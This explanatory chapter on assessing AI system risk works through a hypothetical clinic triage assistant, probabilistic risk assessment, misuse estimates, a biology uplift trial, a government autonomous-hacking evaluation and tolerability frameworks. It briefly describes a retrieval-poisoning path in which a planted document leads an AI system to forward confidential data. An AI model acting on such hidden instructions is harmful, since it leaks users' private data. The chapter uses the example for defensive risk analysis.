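The risk per message is the same in every row. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe the risk as tiny while expecting hundreds of injuries a year. Dstl points out that reducing the risk, the exposure or both makes bad outcomes less likely, and a one-month trial at one clinic reduces the exposure. The clinics also share one model, so a faulty update could affect all 500 on the same morning.

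### Likelihood and confidence

An estimate of likelihood describes the system, while confidence describes the strength of the evidence for that estimate. Suppose one assessor finds 3 misses in 300 urgent messages and another finds 40 in 4,000. Both estimate a miss rate of 1%, but the first result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, and the second with roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. The second assessor can be more confident in the estimate because of the extra testing, which doesn't make the model safer.

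Assessors who report likelihood in words can easily confuse a low likelihood with an unknown one. An assessor who has never looked into whether outsiders could alter a clinic's model might write "low likelihood" when "unknown" would be accurate. It is better to give a range and state the evidence for it. A cautious board can then plan for the upper end of the range without treating it as the most likely value.

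### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely an accident is by breaking it into a sequence of events. The method gained prominence during the Apollo programme. Engineers at nuclear power plants use it to estimate the probability of each sequence that could damage the reactor core, and to decide where another safeguard would help most.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI systems. Engineers can work out the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Records of past failures are also a poor guide to systems that keep gaining abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use wide probability bands instead of precise figures,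 and require assessors to write down their reasoning.

Assessors begin by listing hazards under four kinds of "aspect".

| Aspect | Meaning | A hazard at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | The model misjudges messages that open with an apology |
| Domain knowledge | The subjects it has information about | It knows textbook symptoms better than patients' own descriptions of them |
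| Affordances | The inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act | Anyone can send any number of messages through the web form |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | Patients' health and nurses' time |

To fill the list, assessors can use "bottleneck analysis", in which they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system and hold everything else fixed. At the clinic, they might ask what could go wrong if the assistant could also cancel appointments. They also consider pairs of aspects, because an ability that is harmless alone can become dangerous when combined with, for example, privileged access to a computer system.

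Assessors must look for harm that comes from a system's competence as well as its incompetence. An incompetent model might overlook a heart attack, but one that reliably prioritizes any message mentioning chest pain can also cause harm, because its reliability rewards patients who exaggerate. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms in advanced systems. They also think it is harder to assess, because standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect things the system fails to do.

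Assessors next trace a path from each hazard to the harm. They can work forwards from an aspect of the system or backwards from an injury. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults. The system retrieves the document, follows an instruction hidden in it and forwards confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it. At the clinic, one path starts with an oddly worded message. The model labels it wrongly, the guard misses it because it contains no phrase on the guard's list, and a nurse reads it too late.

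Assessors then estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the model misses 1% of urgent messages, the guard misses half of those, and one in ten of the messages missed by both leads to serious harm, then the chance that an urgent message leads to serious harm this way is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. Using the guard's overall miss rate of 20% would wrongly give 1 in 5,000.

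Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from relatively common events, with odds between 1:1 and 1:10, to events rarer than one in a trillion. They also use six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental harm. They record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong. For the clinic, they might record that the "one in ten" figure is a single doctor's judgement and rests on the assumption that somebody checks the routine pile at weekends.

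When a team estimates likelihood and impact, its members first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and adopt the highest estimate that still seems well justified.

### How well the framework has held up

The evidence for the framework consists mainly of comments from expert reviewers. Wisakanto and colleagues report that specialists in high-consequence risks liked the breakdown of complex scenarios, the records of uncertainty and the practice of working in both directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start, and for more detailed guidance on modelling threats. It is too early to judge whether the framework's estimates are good, because the spreadsheet that implements it was an early version in its first user testing, and studies of how consistently different assessors use it were still to come.

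Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. People find it hard to tell one very low probability from another, and there may be no past events to check their estimates against. The prepared examples can anchor assessors on familiar risks. Two teams may reach different results, and a thorough assessment takes a lot of expertise and time. Assessors who lack access to a system's design or training methods will also have less information to base their estimates on.

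The framework also deliberately favours breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for a survey of how a new general-purpose model might harm society, but the clinic has one narrow service and needs finer distinctions. With 20 missed messages a year, the chance of at least one case of serious harm is about 86%, and with 8 it is about 55%. Both fall in the top likelihood band, which would hide the difference that caused the clinic's assurance case to fail.

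Another limitation is that the framework rates each group of aspects by its worst scenario. This keeps an average from hiding a severe risk, but a system with ten severe risks can get the same rating as a system with one. The overall rating therefore describes the worst case that assessors found rather than the system's total risk.

### The clinic's expected loss from missed messages

To estimate its expected annual loss, the clinic cautiously assumes that the model misses 1% of urgent messages, the upper bound from 300 urgent messages without a miss. This gives the earlier totals of 8 missed messages a year if the two components fail independently, and 20 if their failures overlap. Suppose one missed message in ten causes serious harm, which the board values at £200,000 per case, including treatment, compensation and the injury itself. The expected loss is then 8 × 0.1 × £200,000 = £160,000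 a year, or £400,000 with 20 misses.

The share of missed messages that cause serious harm is the least reliable figure here, because it is based on one doctor's judgement. The assessor can vary it to see how much the risk estimate changes.

| Missed messages a year | One in 20 causes serious harm | One in 10 | One in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | £80,000 | £160,000 | £320,000 |
| 20 | £200,000 | £400,000 | £800,000 |

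The estimated loss varies by a factor of four across plausible values of this figure, and by a factor of two and a half across the disputed values for the guard. The assessor might therefore learn more by reviewing what happened to patients after past delays than by running another thousand test messages.

The assessor should tell the board which inputs are cautious and which are best guesses. If all the inputs are pessimistic upper bounds, their product can be far higher than anyone expects.

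An expected loss is a long-run average and won't match the actual loss in any given year. At 0.8 cases of serious harm a year, the clinic has about a 45% chance of a year with none. At two cases a year, the chance is still nearly 14%, so a first year without serious harm wouldn't show which estimate is right. Whether the clinic should accept the expected loss depends on how much the assistant is worth to it, which is a separate calculation.

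### Why past frequencies mislead about misuse

A model that misreads apologetic messages this year will probably misread a similar share next year, unless someone changes it or patients start writing differently. But people who misuse a system adapt to it. Before the clinic introduced the assistant, few patients had any reason to exaggerate their symptoms in writing, so false claims of urgency would appear rare in its records. Once patients learn that mentioning "chest pain" gets a quick reply, the old frequency is little help in predicting the new one. If the clinic then moves suspicious messages down the queue, some patients will change their wording to avoid suspicion.

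Tools change too. In September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

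These reports don't strictly contradict each other, because attackers could use AI more often without the total number of attacks rising much. But an assessor who relied on October's record would have been out of date within weeks. The NCSC also said attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so more attempts had become worthwhile.

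### Attempts, success and harm

Misuse is easier to estimate in three parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose patients make 1,000 false claims of urgency a year, and each one gets a nurse to read the message early. If each wastes £10 of nurse time, the cost is £10,000 a year. This is small compared with the loss from missed messages, but it excludes the harm from delays in responding to real emergencies. If only one false claim in 10,000 causes a delay that seriously harms someone else, that adds £20,000 a year, twice the cost of the nurses' time.

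The formula also shows that the expected loss from a rare threat can grow even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year to break into the supplier's server and alter the model, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a success would cost £5 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. If cheaper tools raise the number of attempts to 200 a year, the expected loss rises to £1 million.

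The three parts affect each other, so an assessor can't always change one without revising the others. Attackers prefer targets where success is likely and valuable. A better defence may therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, or it may only send attackers to a weaker clinic. Attempts also aren't independent, because someone who finds a working trick can share it with others.

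### Design basis threats

When nobody can estimate the number of attempts at misuse, assessors can specify what the system must withstand. Nuclear engineers do this for accidents with design basis events, such as an earthquake of a stated strength or the rupture of a large pipe. For deliberate attacks, regulators define a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to defeat, including their numbers, equipment, knowledge and any help from insiders. The assessor can then judge whether the protection would hold against such attackers without estimating how often they will attack.

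The clinic might define two attackers. The first is a patient who doesn't want to wait, has read the guard's phrase list on a forum and can send unlimited messages, but has no technical skill. The second is a criminal with a stolen staff password, an AI hacking tool and a weekend to work on the attack. The clinic might decide that it can't reasonably defend against a foreign intelligence service, and record that decision openly.

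The approach gives designers a clear target, but its value depends on where people set it. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was much higher than its designers had planned for. A description of an attacker can also become outdated as tools improve, so the clinic would need to revise its second threat whenever good evidence appears about what an AI hacking tool can do. Two studies from 2026 show how much the form of evidence matters when estimating what AI adds to people's ability to cause harm.

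### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Language models score well on written biology tests, and many researchers worry that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such help works in a real laboratory. The study randomly gave 77 of its 153 participants, who all had very little laboratory experience, access to leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

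Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges didn't know whether a sample came from the group with language models or the group without. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

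Weaker evidence suggested some benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

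The trial was too small to answer its main question because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. Even if language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the uncertainty range on the main result is taken at face value, the language-model group's true success rate could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

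The trial provides evidence about only one part of the misuse formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only for novices using models from mid-2025. It makes a very large benefit for such people unlikely, but doesn't show how many people would try or how much harm they would do. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models have already replaced the ones they tested.

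The trial also showed that expert judgement, on which probabilistic risk assessment depends, can be unreliable. In a companion survey, subject specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the success rates and the difference between the groups. Good scores on written tests were also a poor predictor of the results, possibly because novices don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

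### A test of autonomous hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack computer networks without human help. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a break-in harms no one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

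Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
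| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The result is a large advance on earlier ones. AISI had previously tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on smaller, undefended networks, where the model started with access. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one range and 3 of 10 on another.

The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the network's setup gave the model a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve support a success rate above about 78%, but only on this network and under these conditions.

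The test gives an assessor good evidence about what a model can do when it faces few obstacles. It also affects the estimate of how many attacks will be attempted, because many more people could carry out an attack that costs $168 than one that requires a skilled team. It can't show how many people will try, how often alert defenders would stop them or how much harm a successful attack would do to a particular victim.

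Safeguards may not keep this ability out of reach for as long as a system is in use, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability. It later measured smaller gaps, but cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances. If the clinic expects to use its assistant for five years, its second design basis threat should probably include a criminal with a tool about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

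Hong and colleagues studied people who used AI but had to do the difficult manual work themselves, while AISI studied AI working alone on a task done entirely on computers. The weak effect in the laboratory is therefore no reason to doubt the hacking result, nor does success on the range suggest that novices can now make viruses.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations summarise their risks in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown as green, amber or red. Wisakanto and colleagues use one to convert their likelihood and severity bands into risk levels from 0 to 9. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy for a board to read, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

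Suppose the clinic calls a yearly likelihood below 10% "low" and one from 10% to 50% "medium", and calls any loss between £100,000 and £1 million "moderate". In its matrix, a moderate loss is green if its likelihood is low and amber if its likelihood is medium.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks patients' messages | 9% | £900,000 | Green | £81,000 |
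| The assistant is offline for a week | 12% | £110,000 | Amber | £13,200 |

The matrix ranks the week offline above the leak, although the expected loss from the leak is about six times as large. The leak falls just below the likelihood boundary, and the matrix does not account for how close it is to the top of its severity band. The expected losses of two risks in the same cell can differ even more. A 49% chance of losing £990,000 would also be amber, but its expected loss of about £485,000 is almost 37 times that of the week offline.

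The best-known criticism of this kind is Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. The errors are worst when more likely events tend to be less severe, and a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many systems have this pattern, including the clinic's, where false claims of urgency are frequent but do little harm, while a break-in at the supplier would be rare but very harmful.

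Narrower bands would reduce these errors but not remove them, because every band has an edge. Matrices also rate each scenario separately, so a hundred green risks can look harmless even if their combined expected loss is greater than that of a single red one. A matrix is still useful for deciding which risks to discuss first when the assessor has only rough judgements. Once the clinic has figures, even uncertain ones, it should compare the expected losses and their ranges directly.

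## Weighing the risk against the system's expected value

To decide whether to use the assistant, the clinic's board needs an estimate of its benefits as well as the expected loss of £160,000 a year, because the loss may be worth accepting if the assistant does enough good. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) treats estimating the benefits as part of the assessor's work. It says that AI assurance, unlike the risk management standards it draws on, also covers how effective a system is.

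Expected net value combines the two sides:

*V* = Σ *p*ᵢ*B*ᵢ − Σ *q*ⱼ*H*ⱼ − *C*

Here *B*ᵢ is the value of a possible benefit and *p*ᵢ its probability, *H*ⱼ is the size of a possible harm and *q*ⱼ its probability, and *C* is the cost of buying and running the system. The Σ signs mean the assessor multiplies each benefit or harm by its probability and adds up the results. For events that can happen many times a year, such as missed messages, the expected number of events replaces the probability. Benefits, harms and costs must all be in the same unit, usually money, so someone has to assign a monetary value to injuries.

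Each term measures a difference from what would happen without the system. If the clinic rejects the assistant, nurses will sort all 200,000 messages by hand, and tired nurses overlook emergencies too. An assessor who counts the assistant's misses but not the nurses' will make the assistant look worse than it is. The opposite mistake is to credit the assistant with savings that the clinic could get more cheaply. If the guard's phrase list could save most of the same time by itself, the language model saves little additional time.

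Refusing a useful system therefore means losing its benefits. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody investigates an accident that a rejected system would have prevented. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sets out how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions about risk, gives electricity as an example. Electricity exposes each person to a risk of death of about one in a million a year, but saves many more lives through heating, lighting and life support machines.

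### The clinic's net value

Suppose the assistant saves staff time worth £300,000 a year, net of what the clinic pays the supplier. The clinic then subtracts the expected loss from missed messages and the £10,000 of nurse time wasted on false claims of urgency.

| | Model and guard fail independently | Their failures overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Nurse time wasted | −£10,000 | −£10,000 |
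| Loss from missed messages | −£160,000 (8 a year) | −£400,000 (20 a year) |
| Expected net value | +£130,000 | −£110,000 |

When the clinic ran the guard on messages the model had missed, the result supported the second column. On these figures, the clinic shouldn't launch the assistant until it improves the guard. The net value reaches zero at 14.5 missed messages a year, close to the limit of 15 the board chose for its assurance case. If the assistant is worth £130,000 a year, each three-month delay costs the clinic £32,500.

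Both columns are calculated as if nurses sorting by hand would miss no urgent messages. If they would miss five a year, the assistant adds only 3 or 15 misses, and the net values become +£230,000 and −£10,000. If they would miss six, the net value is positive even in the second column. The benefit also depends on how the clinic uses the time it saves, which would not be worth £300,000 if nurses spent it waiting for the next urgent message.

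The value placed on harm can also reverse the answer. The board chose £200,000 for each case of serious harm.

| Value of one case of serious harm | Net value if failures are independent | Net value if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | +£250,000 | +£190,000 |
| £100,000 | +£210,000 | +£90,000 |
| £200,000 | +£130,000 | −£110,000 |
| £400,000 | −£30,000 | −£510,000 |

The assistant is worth having in both cases below £145,000 and in neither case above £362,500. Between these values, the decision depends on how much the failures overlap.

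The board could compare its figure with the official ones in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which values preventing a death at £1,336,800, a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 and a serious but temporary injury at £20,500, all in 2003 prices. If a tenth of the clinic's serious cases were deaths and the rest were permanent injuries, the average would be about £320,000. The net value would then be about +£34,000 with independent failures and −£350,000 with overlapping ones, before allowing for two decades of inflation.

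### A trial that measured the benefit

The clinic's benefit is an assumption, but a Swedish trial measured the benefit of using AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The control group shows what would have happened without the system, which the clinic can only estimate.

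Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the difference is about 11 women and could be due to chance. The AI group's rate could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than the other group's.

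The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result met that test. The 20% margin is a judgement about how much possible harm people should accept in exchange for other benefits, such as a lighter workload. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), an earlier analysis found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

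For 100,000 women, an assessor could enter some terms of the formula directly and would have to find others elsewhere.

| Term | What the assessor could enter |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 21 fewer, with a plausible range from about 62 fewer to 32 more |
| False alarms | No difference, with about 1,500 in each group |
| Radiologists' work | About 88,000 fewer readings out of 200,000 |
| Value of finding a cancer earlier | Needs evidence on survival, treatment and quality of life |
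| Price of the AI system | Needs the supplier's contract |
| Rare failures, such as a faulty update | Needs a separate risk assessment |

The fourth row is the hardest to fill in. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but some of the extra cancers found might never have caused trouble, and treating them harms the patient. The result may also differ in a country with different equipment or less experienced radiologists. Even so, the measured effects mostly favour AI, so an assessor could reasonably conclude that it is beneficial without assigning a value to every outcome.

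Evidence this good takes years to gather. The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. If AI does save lives, health services that waited for those results gave up more than three years of the benefit. Those that adopted it earlier risked getting worse results than they would have had without AI.

### Tolerability of risk

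Simply adding up expected benefits and harms sets no upper limit on risk. If the assistant saved enough money, those savings could justify any number of injured patients. HSE's main alternative is the tolerability of risk framework, which divides risks into three regions.

In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the broadly acceptable region, risks are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE usually asks for nothing further. In the tolerable region between these two, people accept a risk to gain a benefit, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risk properly, reviews it regularly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

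HSE gives numerical boundaries for risks of death.

| Risk | Boundary |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk becomes unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| A risk imposed on a member of the public becomes unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Either person's risk becomes broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site becomes intolerable | More often than once in 5,000 years |

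HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for instance, the risk of death for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438. Public concern often matters more than the numbers. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary, but HSE still acted against landlords who skipped safety checks.

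The limits may not transfer directly to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that tolerance of risk varies between societies and technologies, and cite a judgement that a death caused by a self-driving vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver.

In the tolerable region, the organisation responsible must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE interprets it as a deliberate bias towards safety that should grow with the risk. No official formula sets the size of the bias, but HSE reports that its inspectors have rules of thumb. A measure may cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times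 for high risks to the public.

HSE's checklist gives an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, preventing it over 25 years is worth only £9,283 in avoided casualties. If cost is compared directly with benefit, the company shouldn't spend more than that. If the benefit is first multiplied by ten, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

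Suppose the clinic could halve its 8 missed messages by spending £150,000 a year on extra checks. The benefit would be £80,000, so the checks would reduce the assistant's net value from +£130,000 to +£60,000, and the clinic would reject them if it simply compared cost with benefit. With a factor of two, the clinic would have to pay up to £160,000 for the same benefit, so it would have to introduce the checks. It couldn't refuse on the grounds that it lacked the money, because HSE ignores an organisation's ability to pay when it judges what is reasonable.

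The framework combines three older approaches, each of which HSE finds inadequate alone. A fixed limit on individual risk can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and a comparison of costs and benefits sets no maximum risk. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. Combining the approaches is a sensible compromise, although the boundaries and the disproportion factor still have to be set by judgement.

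### The benefit-risk judgement for medical devices

Medical regulators often have to accept risks that would be intolerable in a workplace. Surgery to implant a heart valve kills some patients, but many of the survivors would have died without it. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, therefore sets no fixed limit on the yearly risk of death. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and reduce each risk through design, protective measures and safety information. If a risk still fails the criteria and they can't practicably reduce it further, they may try to show that the medical benefits of the device's intended use outweigh the risk. They must also judge all the remaining risks together.

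European law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. In the United States, regulators also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients would accept for the benefit. This structured judgement doesn't require converting every outcome into money.

ISO 14971 defines benefit in terms of a person's health, the management of patients or public health, so the clinic's £300,000 would count only to the extent that patients gained from it. If nurses used the time to call people back sooner, that could be a medical benefit, but if the clinic employed fewer nurses instead, patients would bear a new risk so that it could spend less on wages. AI-supported mammography is easier to defend by this standard, because the women who bear the risk of a missed cancer may also have a cancer found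 earlier.

### Objections to expected net value

The clinic saves money while its patients suffer the missed emergencies, and a single expected value doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore regard tolerability as a social and political question about who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patients and one in ten cases of serious harm is fatal. With 20 missed messages a year, the average patient's risk of death is 1 in 100,000, well within HSE's tolerable region. But 18 of the 20 missed messages use unusual wording, and if 1,000 of the patients write all 18, their risk is about 1 in 5,600, which is above HSE's limit for the public.

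A limit on each person's risk gives better protection than an expected-value calculation, even one that finds the net value for each group and gives more weight to those who are worse off. Such a calculation would reveal the problem to the clinic, but a large enough saving could still outweigh it. HSE recommends assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, so that a low average doesn't hide a group in danger.

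Minor risks may also become intolerable when a system repeats them many times. If 500 clinics each gain £130,000 a year, the total is £65 million, but the systems also cause about 400 cases of serious harm. The public might reject that exchange even if every clinic's board accepted its own share. An expected-value calculation includes all 400 cases if it covers every clinic. It is harder to compare many small harms with a few large ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of distress from a widely used language model and pollution from an AI-controlled chemical plant.

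A sum also treats ten accidents that kill one person each the same as one accident that kills ten. HSE believes society is more averse to the single large accident and wants decisions to reflect this. Its specialists have been less sure how to do this. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, noted that research had questioned building this aversion into the calculation and preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

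Some harms can't be undone. A clinic can correct a bad phrase list but can't make leaked messages private again. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision might do before anyone notices it, and whether recovery is possible. Expected value can account for this if the assessor compares whole plans. Suppose the board thinks the clinic's two cases are equally likely. A five-year contract with no way out has an expected net value of £50,000. If a year's records would show which case is true and the clinic could then leave, the value rises to £270,000. But leaving wouldn't undo the first year's injuries, and assessors who ask only whether to launch may never consider a contract that lets the clinic leave.

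Estimates are least reliable for rare catastrophes, which can dominate the total. Suppose a malicious update to all 500 clinics would cause £10 billion of harm. If its probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is £1 million, which hardly affects the total gain of £65 million. A probability of 1 in 100 raises the expected loss to £100 million and makes the programme's expected value negative. HSE acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, and warns in its checklist that some inputs may vary by a factor of three or more.

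HSE's limits have the same problem, because checking whether an accident will happen more than once in 5,000 years requires an estimate of its frequency. Where that estimate is little more than a guess, it makes sense to rely on safeguards that help whatever the probability is, such as sending each update to a few clinics first. Expected net value is most useful for frequent, measurable effects and for choosing between options that already meet limits on individual and catastrophic risk.

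### How AI developers treat benefits, and who accepts the risk

AI companies face the catastrophe problem on a much larger scale. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable. The frameworks differ in how much weight they give to benefits.

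Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a "risk-benefit determination". Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on its models' risks and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify those risks. The policy gives no formula for weighing the two. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

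Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current one allows for a "marginal risk" argument, which compares the risk from Anthropic's models with the risks that other companies' models would pose anyway. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. HSE's framework would normally rule out an activity with an unacceptable risk.

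Comparing a decision with its realistic alternative is sound in principle, which is why the clinic should count its nurses' mistakes. But those mistakes don't depend on whether the clinic buys the assistant, whereas AI companies respond to one another. If five companies each reason that the other four will continue, all five will continue, even if each would prefer that they all stop. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and thinks third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It also commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

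Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to setting a fixed limit on risk. Staff record a model's anticipated benefits early on, but these don't offset a catastrophic risk. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta says it will deploy the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Cost still matters to some extent, since for the most dangerous models Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

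OpenAI also ties safeguards to levels of capability. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which requires stronger safeguards. Such safeguards can be expensive, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

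At Anthropic and Meta, the people who accept the remaining risk work for the company that profits from the model, while most of those exposed to a catastrophe would be outsiders. Anthropic will commission a public outside review in some circumstances, but the reviewers can't veto its decision. The clinic has a smaller version of this conflict, because its board is responsible for both the budget and patients' safety. An assessor can report the net value, the risk to the most exposed patients and the assumptions behind both. The board has to decide whether to accept the risk, and patients' representatives should have a say in that decision before the assistant starts sorting messages.

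## Choosing how deep the assessment should go

An afternoon's design review and months of testing can both end in a signed conclusion. Readers shouldn't rely on both conclusions equally, so the assessor has to say how deep the assessment went. Somebody also has to decide how much depth is worth paying for.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The accounting standard ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

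In a reasonable assurance report on the clinic's assistant, the practitioner would make a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the assistant meets the criteria in all material respects". In a limited assurance report, the practitioner would write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the assistant fails to meet the criteria. A practitioner who had done very little work could truthfully write this, so readers also need the summary of the work performed.

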